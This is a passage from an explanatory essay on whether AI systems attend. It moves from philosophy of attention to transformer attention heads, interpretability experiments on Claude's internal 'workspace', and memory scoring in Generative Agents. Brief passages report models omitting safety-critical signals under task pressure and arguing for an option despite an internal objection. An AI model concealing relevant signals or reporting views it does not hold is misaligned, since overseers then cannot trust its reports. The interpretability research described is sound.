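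Robyn Waller, commenting on the paper, objects that these are not the only possibilities. An intention, for example, is neither an action nor a reflex. It is a state of the person that can help to make what she does an action without being a further action itself. Henry himself thinks Wu's best reply is of this kind, with attention as a component of action. On this view, the footballer's seeing the ball is part of her kick, so she doesn't need to select first in a separate act.

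In the discussion, Wu accepts this and says the phrase "selection for action" has caused some of the trouble. He took it from the psychologists Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann, who probably used "action" to mean only a response, such as a movement. Strictly, attention guides a response, and the two together make up the action. This stops the regress and explains how the contribution can be the agent's without being another thing she does.

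Henry's remaining worry is that attending is sometimes an action in its own right, so it can't be merely a component of one. When a concertgoer decides to listen to the oboe, keeps still, and listens, her attending seems to be such an action.

Wu answers that this action also has a response, which is a change in how the concertgoer hears the music, with the oboe standing out more. He cites a 2004 study by Marisa Carrasco and colleagues, which found that attending to an object increases its apparent contrast. The concertgoer's hearing of the oboe guides the sharpening of that hearing, just as seeing a ball guides a kick.

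Henry objects that this makes her attending a means to something else. On this view, she selects the oboe to change how it sounds, whereas people can apparently attend to a thing for its own sake. Wu denies that they can, if this means attending with no response at all. He thinks a person always does something more specific, such as following an object with her eyes, memorizing it or sharpening her perception of it. He asks how anyone would learn to attend without responding, since there would be no result to keep track of. Henry admits that his intuition may not carry much weight.

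Sebastian Watzl, another commenter, objected that if voluntary listening contains attention that isn't an action, as the component reply says, then it seems to contain some involuntary attention, for which there is no evidence. Wu and Henry both answered that a component need not be involuntary, because the concertgoer's intention brought about the state that guides her listening, even though being in that state isn't an act. Watzl largely accepted this once Wu had distinguished attention as a state from attending as a process.

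### Competition among neurons

Henry's other objection comes from neuroscience. A visual neuron responds to stimuli in one region, called its receptive field, and fires most strongly for a preferred stimulus, such as a line at a particular angle. If a preferred and a non-preferred stimulus both fall in this region, some neurons respond at an intermediate rate. But when the animal attends to one of the two in order to act on it, these neurons fire as if only that stimulus were present, as though their receptive fields had shrunk around it.

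Robert Desimone and John Duncan (1995) explained such findings by biased competition. Stimuli compete to control the neuron's response, and the animal's task biases the competition in favour of one of them. A stimulus can also have an advantage because it is striking. On their view, attention emerges from this competition rather than from a separate mechanism that directs it like a spotlight.

Henry thinks this puts cause and effect in a different order from Wu's account of the concertgoer, in which attention sharpens her perception. If Desimone and Duncan are right, and if the change in the neurons is also a change in what the person perceives, then the sharpened perception is part of her attention. Biased competition also conflicts more deeply with the Many-Many Problem, because Wu describes the agent as choosing among inputs she already has, whereas in biased competition attending helps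 to shape those inputs.

Wu replies that the theory is a model of neural activity, and that one can't infer a theory of attention or experience directly from it. He accepts that attention is not a spotlight, and he holds that the agent's intention biases the competition. He also suggests that what Henry treats as one neural change may be two. A neuron's receptive field might first shrink around an object, which selects it, and the selected state might then guide a further change that sharpens the object's details. Henry concedes that he used "sharpening" loosely, to cover several effects. But he doubts that anyone needs to pick a target before shifting attention to it, since picking the target would already be attending to it.

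Wu's account of deliberate attending survives if there are two changes in the order he suggests. If there is only one, then shifting one's attention is an action that attention does not guide. In the same discussion, Jennings proposed that Wu allow this exception by treating attending as a "pure" action that needs no selection before it. Henry responds that Wu would then need a new account of how action differs from reflex, because Wu had explained the difference by saying that every action involves selection.

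Biased competition helps explain how the slamming door draws attention, because a loud noise and an intention can influence the same competition. But it leaves the subject's role unclear. Jennings objects that calling attention an emergent result of many local interactions suggests that control always comes from lower-level processes, and she thinks the data don't settle whether it does.

Henry also presses Wu on capture. In one kind of model, the brain computes a map of how conspicuous each location in view is, and attention automatically goes to the most conspicuous one. A person whose brain worked like this could not have attended to anything else at that moment. Wu answers that a shift the person couldn't have avoided would be a reflex. He suspects that such cases are uncommon, because brain activity is noisy and people's goals influence what captures them. This suggests that the reader's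 first jolt at the noise may be a reflex, while her wondering who slammed the door is attention, because the noise now guides her thinking.

Henry mentions evidence that people's past also influences what captures their attention. Things they have attended to before are more likely to capture it again, perhaps because attending to them brought a reward. If so, capture works partly like a habit. Most of this evidence concerns effects from one experimental trial to the next, so it is far from showing that what distracts a person reflects what she cares about. But it suggests that attention can depend on a person's history even when it goes against her present intention.

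### What a machine would need

Suppose a language agent is editing a program when an error message arrives in its input. To attend to the message on Wu's account, the agent would need several inputs and several possible responses, and the message would have to guide one of those responses, for instance by leading the agent to stop editing and open a log file. The state that guided the response would also have to belong to the agent as a whole. Extra weight for the message in some internal calculation would not be enough, just as it is not enough for new objects to look brighter to Wu's creature. The agent would need an intention only if the attention were voluntary. If the surrounding program shut everything down whenever an error occurred, that would be closer to a reflex.

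At the end of his paper, Henry sketches a version of selection for action that would have us look inside the agent. On this version, attention results when a motive guides a process that brings perception into a state fit to satisfy that motive. To attend in this sense, a machine would need competing representations and a goal of its own that biased the competition. If its goal was simply to attend to the error message, the altered representation would be enough, without any further response.

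Jennings would require much more. The agent would need interests of its own that could conflict, and a large-scale process that resolved the conflicts and controlled the smaller processes within it. It would also need a body, because Jennings holds that only embodied beings have interests. A language agent has limits, such as the size of its context window, and can receive conflicting instructions, but on her account limits give rise to a subject when they are the limits of a body in a world of roughly its own scale. On this view, a text-only agent could drop its task as soon as an error appeared, and resume it afterwards, without the error having grabbed anyone's attention.

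## Attention heads in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. The title refers to components called attention heads, and a large model has thousands of them. If having attention heads were enough for attending, every language agent would attend to something whenever it ran, and the conditions that Wu, Henry and Jennings place on attention would hardly matter.

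### Queries, keys and values

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. At first a word has the same vector wherever it occurs, and each layer then adjusts the vector to fit the context. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy". The vector for "it" must take in information from "class", and attention heads move that information.

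A head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, whose numbers come from training, to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value the head passes on. The formula is

softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables with one query, key or value per row. *QK*ᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns the scores for each query into weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

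Suppose a head that tends to link pronouns to names processes the three tokens "Maria", "waved" and "she", and the query for "she" is (2, 1, 0, 1). Keys have four entries, so √*d* is 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (10, 0) |
| waved | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (0, 10) |
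| she | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (5, 5) |

Adding the values in these proportions gives (8.65, 1.35), which is close to Maria's (10, 0). After one more multiplication, the network adds the result to the vector for "she", so later layers can treat "she" as Maria.

"Waved" still contributes 11 per cent. In models that write text, a token can't draw on later tokens, but every earlier token gets some weight, because exponentials are always positive. A token that scores ten points lower than another gets only about one 22,000th as much weight. Ordinary language models use graded weights like these, but *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) also defines "hard" heads, which give all the weight to the token with the highest score. A hard head would output exactly (10, 0) here, with no contribution from "waved".

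One set of weights can capture only one kind of relation at a time, so each layer has many heads. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that the network splits its queries, keys and values into smaller vectors, one set per head, and the heads work in parallel. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers with 96 heads each, so it computes 9,216 sets of weights for every token.

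Some heads specialise. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes heads that link a verb to its object, such as "baked" to "cake", or a pronoun to the person it refers to, such as "her" to "lawyer".

### Where the name came from

The word "attention" entered this field through machine translation. Early neural translators compressed a whole sentence into a single vector before translating it, and they did much worse on long sentences. To address this, Bahdanau and colleagues in 2015 gave the translator access to its vectors for all the words, with weights that it recomputed as it translated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as the origin of the transformer's attention mechanism. The method did not rest on any finding that these translators attend as people do.

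In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023) argues that engineers reinvented kernel smoothing, which Nadaraya and Watson each published in 1964. A kernel smoother estimates an unknown quantity at a new point by averaging the known quantities at other points, with more weight on points more similar to the new one. In an attention head, the query is the new point, the keys are the known points, and the values are the quantities to average. Shalizi calls the name "attention" "at best a joke". He says human attention is selective and depends on the state of the organism, while a head gives some weight to everything and bases its weights only on similarity.

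The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano makes a similar complaint in *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* (2025). He says that transformer attention scores the relationship between every pair of words, whereas attention in cognitive neuroscience means adjusting what the brain processes according to expectations or the will.

Both are right that the name is no evidence of attention, but their objections don't rule out a role for heads in a larger system's attending. Graded weights are compatible with some theories of human attention. One, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that attention consists in weighting sensory information by how precise the brain expects it to be. Wu's account also allows other inputs to have some influence. The football can guide your kick even if the basketball next to it makes you a little more careful.

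The objection about the organism's state is weaker than it looks, because a head's attention weights do depend on the state of the network. The head computes its query from the current token's vector, which earlier layers have already changed based on the preceding text, including the user's instructions. The same word can therefore produce a different query when the task is different. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), which also treats heads as kernel smoothers, adds that the network learns its measure of similarity and that this measure can be asymmetric, so "she" may match "Maria" strongly without the reverse being true. This doesn't settle whether the network's state includes anything like a will.

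The fact that a head is "only" a weighted average also proves little. Millière and Buckner (2024) warn in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that redescribing a model as matrix multiplication can't settle what it is capable of. We can also describe a person's attention in terms of cells and chemicals.

### Is a head like a neuron?

A better argument against counting heads as attention is that a head seems to stand to a model much as a neuron stands to a person, and neither Wu nor Jennings thinks that a neuron attends. The head in the example has no intention that its selection of "Maria" could serve. Its immediate effect is to change some numbers that the next layer uses, and it doesn't choose a word or call a tool. If this were attending, GPT-3 would be attending in 9,216 ways at every token, and it would make little sense to ask which of them was the model's own.

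The comparison is imperfect because a head does more than a typical neuron. It compares the current token with thousands of others and carries information across the text, so it is closer to a small circuit. A head may not even be a natural unit. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether a single function is spread across several heads. But a small circuit is still only part of a system, and dividing the system differently wouldn't make any of its parts a subject.

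Cognitive scientists have used attention heads to model memory in reading. A reader who reaches the last word of "The keys to the cabinet are" has to connect "are" with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. According to one theory, cue-based retrieval, the verb supplies cues such as "noun" and "plural", which retrieve whatever in memory fits them best. This process is much like the way an attention head matches a query vector against key vectors.

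*Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) builds on the parallel by testing which changes to a transformer's attention best predict people's reading times and judgements of grammar. One change lowers a token's score the further away the token is. Another lowers the score if the tokens in between have already drawn a lot of attention. The paper notes that none of these mechanisms was originally designed as a model of human language processing.

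If heads resemble this kind of retrieval, they are a poor match for attention that a subject directs. Readers don't usually decide to look for a verb's grammatical subject. They may need to find it before they can think about what the sentence says. If so, this retrieval is more like the binding of visual features, which on Wu's account is only a precondition for attending.

### What the heads do together

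The case for counting heads starts from the fact that, in a standard transformer, only the heads move information from one token to another, while the other components work on each token separately. So if an error message near the start of the context window affects a tool call at the end, the heads must have carried its influence there. Together, they help determine which parts of the input shape the output, and Wu's account is about this link between input and response.

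The simplest well-studied case needs two heads. Suppose a text mentions "Tomasz Wilk" and, a page later, says "Tomasz" again. The first head has recorded in the vector for "Wilk" that "Tomasz" came before it. At the second "Tomasz", the other head, called an induction head, attends to the token that followed "Tomasz" earlier, which is "Wilk", and makes "Wilk" more likely as the next word.

According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), Olsson and colleagues gave six lines of evidence that induction heads are a main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. One is that the heads appear at the point in training when this ability sharply improves. Here a selection does guide a response, even if only the next word.

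Wu's 2011 paper also suggests how many brief selections could add up to one longer spell of attention. In Wu's example, a wolf chasing its prey stays in a single state of attending to the animal, while the underlying selections change constantly with the terrain. In the same way, an agent might attend to an error message for a thousand tokens while its heads computed new attention weights at each one. No single head would attend, but the heads would make up the changing process that underlies the agent's steadier state.

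But the wolf's selections serve its hunting. The heads would need a comparable connection with the agent's goals, and here transformers differ from animals. A user's request reaches the model as more text, and heads have to carry information from it before it can affect which other tokens get weight. Training has already fixed how heads respond to instructions, so this doesn't start a regress. But because the request is also text, a head can treat a goal and a distraction in much the same way, as tokens whose keys match a query to some degree.

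### What would decide it

Suppose a coding agent has an error message and a warning in its context window, and it opens the file named in the error message. The activity of its attention heads might constitute the agent's attending to the error message. Or it might only enable the agent to attend, by making both messages available to another process that selects which one to act on.

The lack of a bottleneck gives some support to the second possibility. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point out that a transformer's attention mechanism has equal access to all earlier tokens at once, however far back they are. On their theory, the human workspace takes in one representation at a time, which is why people absorbed in a task can fail to see someone in a gorilla suit.

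*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes a similar lapse in models: when given a particular task, they can leave out safety-critical signals that they could otherwise report. The paper argues that limited capacity can't be the cause, and suggests that the task changes what the model reports. If so, the heads may pass on a signal that still has no effect on the answer, and the selection that matters for the response may depend on more than the heads' attention weights.

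Looking at the weights can't settle the matter. Early researchers plotted them as maps of what a model focused on and used the maps to explain its output. Critics then showed that the weights don't reliably show which inputs drive a prediction. One reason is that the weights don't depend on the values. If Maria's value in the example were (0, 0), she would still get 84 per cent of the weight, but the head would pass on nothing about her. Later layers can also cancel what a head contributes or make no use of it.

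Researchers therefore change a network's internal state and see what happens. Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey describes a study in which erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to subjects. With the coding agent, researchers could keep the text the same, ask the agent to deal with the warning instead, and see whether the heads now gave the warning more influence. They could then block that change and see whether the agent went back to the error message.

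A positive result would show that the selection responds to the task and guides what the agent does, and we can't say that much about binding or binocular rivalry. It wouldn't show that the selection partly constitutes the agent's attending, because blocking a mere precondition of attending would also change the agent's behaviour. Researchers would also have to check whether any later process chose between the messages after the heads had delivered both. If none did, and the heads' selection kept matching what the agent acted on across many tasks, there would be good reason to say that the agent's attending, if it attends at all, consists partly in that selection.

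Settling that "if" requires evidence about behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that matching circuits to everyday psychological categories risks addressing the question at the wrong level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) defines attention by what a whole system can do, such as concentrating on what matters to its current goals, ignoring distractions, and noticing unexpected changes. Having attention heads is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing tests of these abilities.

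Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, propose an experiment that combines both kinds of evidence. Drawing on philosophers such as Watzl and Christopher Mole, they treat attention as a changing set of priorities that regulates thought, and they suggest looking inside a model for a representation of its own attention. If disturbing that representation predictably changed both what the model prioritised and what it reported, the reports would be more than imitations of human talk. They intend this as a test for consciousness, but a representation that steered many heads at once would also be a better candidate than any single head for the whole system's contribution to attention. Finding it would require knowing why heads put their weight where they do, which Jermyn and colleagues regard as the core unsolved problem.

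## A model told to hold a concept in mind while copying a sentence

People can copy out a sentence while thinking about something else. Researchers at Anthropic told the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. The model wrote the sentence without mentioning fruit, but the researchers found a representation of "orange" inside the network partway through the word "crookedly".

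Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues describe this and many other experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They argue that a small part of the model's internal activity works like the global workspace Baars proposed for the brain. If they are right, the model has a kind of selection that is much closer to the level of the whole system than the weighting done by a single attention head.

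### Finding what a model is poised to say

After its last layer, a transformer converts each token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. It doesn't convert the vectors in its middle layers this way, but the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, can translate those into token scores too.

1. Take the vector for one token at a middle layer, and calculate how a tiny change to it would alter the final vectors for that token and all later ones. The table of these rates of change is a Jacobian.
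2. Repeat this for many tokens in a thousand passages of ordinary text, and average the tables.
3. To read a vector from a new text, multiply it by the averaged table and apply the model's own final conversion, which gives a score for every word.
4. Sort the scores. The words at the top are the ones that this internal state would, on average, make the model more likely to write, either now or later.

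In symbols, the averaged table for layer *ℓ* is

*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)], with *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) is the vector for token *t* at layer *ℓ*, and E is the average over tokens and passages. A state might lead to the word "orange" in one text for reasons peculiar to that text, and averaging leaves only the general tendency to produce the word.

The lens gives every word a direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of states that can be formed by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they match the next word. Gurnee and colleagues therefore focus on the layers between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the network. Their basic lens covers only single tokens,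 so "blackmail" shows up as "black".

The researchers also changed the representations they were reading, because a readout could be a by-product, as maps of attention weights sometimes are. When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, it answered "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of the "Rugby" direction, it answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representation of each item into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part, although the outside part carried about 93 per cent of the variation.

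### Fruit, sums and line lengths

In the citrus experiment, "orange" was the top word in the readout at several layers while the model was writing the "ook" of "crookedly". Other layers showed words for the activity, such as "thinking", "focused" and "imagery". The last layers showed "edly", the rest of the word. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then, at later layers, to "seven".

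Some of this apparent obedience is probably priming. The concept almost never appeared in the readout unless the prompt mentioned it, but a mention without any instruction to think about it was enough to make it appear on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on the concept added only a little. The evidence of control is better in the other direction, because the concept appeared much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task than when the prompt only mentioned it.

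The experiment also fits Wu's account less well than it first seems, because the representation of "orange" does not guide the copying. Wu could reply that keeping something in mind is itself a response, as he does when Henry asks about listening to an oboe. Jennings could accept the case more easily, since the copying could be habitual while the fruit had priority.

Another experiment connects selection with a response more directly. Language models track how many characters a line contains, which helps them place line breaks correctly. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage with lines of about 46 characters and gave it different tasks. When it only had to continue the passage, it broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties did not change the line break.

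When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at twenty places in the prompt and the model answered 46. After the swap it answered 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". Results were similar across eleven passages. The count was available for the line break all along, but it entered the J-space when the model had to report it or do something unusual with it, and the answer then depended on what the J-space contained.

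Binding and binocular rivalry differ from this case because neither supplies something that the task calls for and that then guides the response. But information can also be in the J-space without guiding the response. With eight passages in different languages, the name of the language appeared there about equally often whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the language the model named and changed its choice of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. By the standard Wu applies to background beliefs, a word in the readout is at most a candidate for attention until an intervention shows that the response depends on it.

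### Forbidden thoughts and forbidden answers

People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same effect by telling the model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge, or one of 39 other things, while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept reached the top five words of the readout in nearly every trial.

Telling the model not to think about something left the concept in the J-space about as often as simply mentioning it did. The concept may therefore have been there only because the prohibition contained the word. This weakens the argument that, because people also fail to control what they think about, a selection that goes against an instruction is more like a person's attention than a head's weighting is.

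When the model was told not to think about the concept, words beginning with "fail" reached the top five alongside it in 93 per cent of trials, and "damn" did so in 82 per cent. In the base model, the network before it was trained to be an assistant, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent. Neither kind of word appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure to suppress the concept. They acknowledge that the words might be a reaction to the instruction itself, and since suppression almost always failed with these prompts, there were hardly any successes to compare.

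A different experiment tested control over what the model says. Psychologists sometimes ask people to avoid an answer that a hidden cue has suggested, because people can give such an answer without being aware of the cue but have trouble deliberately avoiding it. In the version for Claude, a sentence described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. The researchers used 63 such items on which the model reliably did both.

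The researchers then removed the direction for the implied concept, here "France", at one of two depths. Removing it late in the workspace layers, between 75 and 92 per cent of the way through the network, made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Removing it early, between 38 and 54 per cent, hardly affected naming, but the model failed to avoid the word about five times as often. Removing a different concept of the same kind, such as another country, raised failures only slightly, so general damage to the network doesn't explain the result.

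This is a better case of control than the forbidden bridge. To avoid "France", the model has to use the fact that the sentence implies France to guide its choice of another country. The same concept leads to opposite behaviour under different instructions, and the early representation matters much more for one behaviour than for the other.

### Limits and competition

If selection into the J-space resembles human attention, the model should perform worse when it does two things at once. The researchers asked it to copy a sentence while concentrating on two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals. Both often appeared at the same token, at close to the rate expected if they were independent (0.46, against 0.53 in a control that paired readouts from separate prompts). When the model had to concentrate on one concept and work out a sum, the concept and the answer appeared at different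 tokens and almost never together (0.09, against 0.29 in the control). The answer still appeared somewhere in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when the sum was the only extra task.

Estimates of how much the J-space holds depend on what one counts.

| What the researchers counted | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Word directions active at one layer and token | About 25 |
| Unrelated words from a list, across all the workspace layers | About 6 |
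| Unrelated words from a list, at a single layer | 1 or 2 |
| Related words from a list of 80, such as animals | Nearly all 80, including words still to come |

The last figure suggests that the model represents the category "animals" through many animal words at once, instead of storing 80 separate items. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals largely disappeared within a few words.

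Dehaene and Naccache hold that information enters the brain's workspace all at once or not at all, an effect they call ignition. They suggested testing the model for it, and a later draft of the paper included a test. The researchers blended the input vectors of two countries and placed the blend after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the network's state reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, the state was close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them.

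This is evidence that readings compete, but not yet that the model attends. As in binocular rivalry, one reading of an ambiguous input prevails although nothing in the task favours it, so Wu would not count this as selection by the model.

Attention heads help carry J-space content from one token to another. Gurnee and colleagues scored the heads in the workspace layers on how strongly and faithfully they copied J-space directions, then switched off the top 1 per cent. The model's most likely next word changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when they switched off random heads. But at the worst-affected layers, the readout kept only 67 per cent of its top 25 words, compared with 86 per cent for random heads.

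The researchers also inserted a concept such as "lightning" into the network and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. Without those heads, the model reported the right concept 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent, so the heads affect what it can report. But J-space directions connect more strongly to the parts of heads that move information than to the queries and keys that determine where it comes from, so much of what steers the heads may lie outside the J-space.

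### Who does the selecting?

On most of these tests, there is more reason to attribute selection into the J-space to the whole model than there is for the weights of one attention head. The selection changes with the task, and the same content can serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Such swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with small numbers, so either content is far from universally shared across uses or the lens misses some of the sharing. With the most active J-space content removed, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero.

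The main gap in the case is that nobody has explained how content gets in. Gurnee and colleagues write that the effect of the task suggests "some analog of attentional selection", but say they haven't identified the mechanism. The mechanism matters because it could raise the same problem as the woman's glass. A part of the network might retrieve the line length when a question requires it, which would only enable the model to attend.

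This problem is less serious on Wu's later version of his account, which requires only that an intention bring one of the subject's states to guide the response. One could look for something in the network that functions as the intention. Words for the mental act, such as "focused", appear at earlier layers than the fruit or the answer to the sum. If removing them kept the fruit from appearing, that would be some evidence that a representation of the task controls which concepts appear.

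Being told to concentrate on fruit wouldn't by itself show that the model isn't the one attending, though a sceptic could also raise this objection. Cherry's participants repeated one stream of speech because he told them to, and psychologists don't conclude that Cherry did the attending. The deciding question is whether the instruction gives rise to an intention of the model's own, and these experiments don't settle it.

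Anthropic asked outside researchers for their assessments and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, the philosophers and cognitive scientists Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish three claims. The weakest is that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and use in reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, and that shared mechanisms control what enters the stream and what effects its contents have. The strongest is that the stream is a global workspace in the traditional sense, connecting separate specialised modules.

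They think the evidence for a privileged set is strong. They see signs of a stream, such as the capacity limits and the heads that carry J-space content, but are not convinced that there is one. Some representations may be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with fiction, with little connection between the two. The lens would pick out both kinds, since it detects anything that makes the model more likely to say a word. For the same reason, the wide effects of J-space content are not very surprising. The paper also does not show that the model has separate modules for a traditional workspace to connect.

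Whether the accessible representations form a set or a stream matters to the question of who attends. A set could come from many small selections that share only a format. A stream whose present contents influenced what came next would be more like the large-scale process that Jennings identifies with the subject, although she would still require a body and interests.

Dehaene and Naccache are more confident. They call the finding a landmark and think the model meets their first criterion for machine consciousness, which is that selected information becomes available throughout the system. They see only preliminary signs of the second, self-monitoring. They also list differences from the brain: the J-space has no dedicated neurons, the network has no self-sustaining activity when there is nothing to process, and the model has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Butlin and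 his co-authors treat the results as evidence that information in the model is accessible in the way conscious information is in people, but remain very uncertain whether the model has any experience.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, leaves the comparison with a global workspace to others. He is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives a rough view of it. But his account of how this memory fills up is a reason to be cautious about calling everything in it selected, because looking up facts in advance is closer to setting out options than to choosing among them. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", for example, it looks up basketball, Chicago and much else before there is any way to tell which of these facts it will need.

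Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model from another company. They had moderate success with instructions to hold something in mind, and found a weak but positive effect when they swapped what the model would report. Their tests of planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of their own errors or the model's weaker abilities. In questions with a hidden intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step, so those results don't show that the model reasoned through the step. Nanda was surprised that telling a model to think about something works at all, and has no good explanation of how it works.

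His group also found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in Qwen's readout on ambiguous sentences, which the original paper had not reported. Qwen normally recognised one such sentence, "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", as a pun, but when the group suppressed these tokens, it sometimes praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. The result is preliminary, and simply deleting the tokens had little effect. If it holds up, some J-space content helps determine what the model does with a sentence, and in that respect is more like an intention than a stored fact.

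### The Assistant's point of view

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to answer as a character that Anthropic's researchers call the Assistant. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space before and after this training. In one example, a user says they took 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. At that point in the message, the base model's readout had words such as "pain" and "feels", while the later model's had "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose of 1,000 milligrams, the later model's readout had "safe", and the base model's stayed the same.

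The researchers found the same pattern in nine messages where the user mentioned a bereavement in passing and ten where the user described a hazard without recognising it. Both models wrote suitable replies, but in the later model, words such as "grief" or "danger" ranked near the top while it was still reading the user's message. In the base model, they usually didn't rank that high until the reply began.

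The later model's readouts also contained reactions to its own output. When it played another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared at the start of its turn. When the researchers made it begin an answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, "BUT" appeared immediately after the choice. It still argued for that option in 88 per cent of cases, so the apparent objection had little effect on what it wrote.

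The overdose example partly answers the worry about outside instructions. Nobody told the model to look for danger, and the user didn't ask about it. The danger became prominent because of priorities the model acquired in training, somewhat as a person's history affects what captures her attention. A more modest explanation is that the later model no longer has to predict what the user will write next, so it can prepare its reply instead. The two explanations are compatible, since preparing a reply as the Assistant involves picking out what matters to the Assistant.

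Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the workspace exists before the character does. The base model already has a J-space that it uses for reasoning, but its contents don't favour any one point of view. If that is right, having a workspace is not enough to make the model a subject with concerns of its own. Their finding also leaves open whether later training creates such a subject or only teaches the network to represent what one particular character would notice.

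## Memory retrieval by a fixed formula in simulated characters

Nobody wrote a rule for what enters the J-space, and researchers haven't yet worked out what determines it. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a much simpler case involving simulated characters. A short formula outside the language model selects which of a character's memories the model receives, and anyone can work through it by hand.

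Twenty-five characters live in Smallville, a town modelled on the computer game The Sims. Each starts with a paragraph of biography. John Lin's says that he keeps the pharmacy, loves his family and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The program splits the paragraph into short statements, which become his first memories, and then adds a sentence for each thing he does or perceives. This list, called the memory stream, also contains his plans and general conclusions that a language model draws from his experiences two or three times a day. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT that could not process the whole list at once.

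Selecting memories addresses the lack of space, and it can also make a character's answers more specific. The researchers asked Isabella, who works at the café, what she was passionate about. Given a summary of all her experiences, the model produced a vague answer about organising events and keeping the café clean. Given only the memories that the formula picked out, it produced an answer about making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party. The selection therefore guides what the character says.

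Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026) report in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* that most retrieval-based memory systems for agents still use this kind of scoring formula, and that later systems mostly refine or replace one of its parts.

### Recency, importance and relevance

The formula gives every memory in the list a score:

score = *α*₁ × recency + *α*₂ × importance + *α*₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights (the *α*s) to 1.

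Recency is 0.995 to the power of *h*, where *h* is the number of hours of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. It halves about every 138 hours, or just under six days. Each retrieval resets *h* to zero, so a memory that has come up once is more likely to come up again soon. Human attention may work similarly, if Henry is right that things people have attended to before are more likely to capture their attention again.

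Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. When the program adds a memory to the list, it prompts the language model to rate how poignant the memory is likely to be, with brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking someone out on a date 8.

Relevance measures how close the memory is to a query, a piece of text about the current situation. The memory and the query each have an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the program calculates the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The cosine is higher when the texts are closer in meaning.

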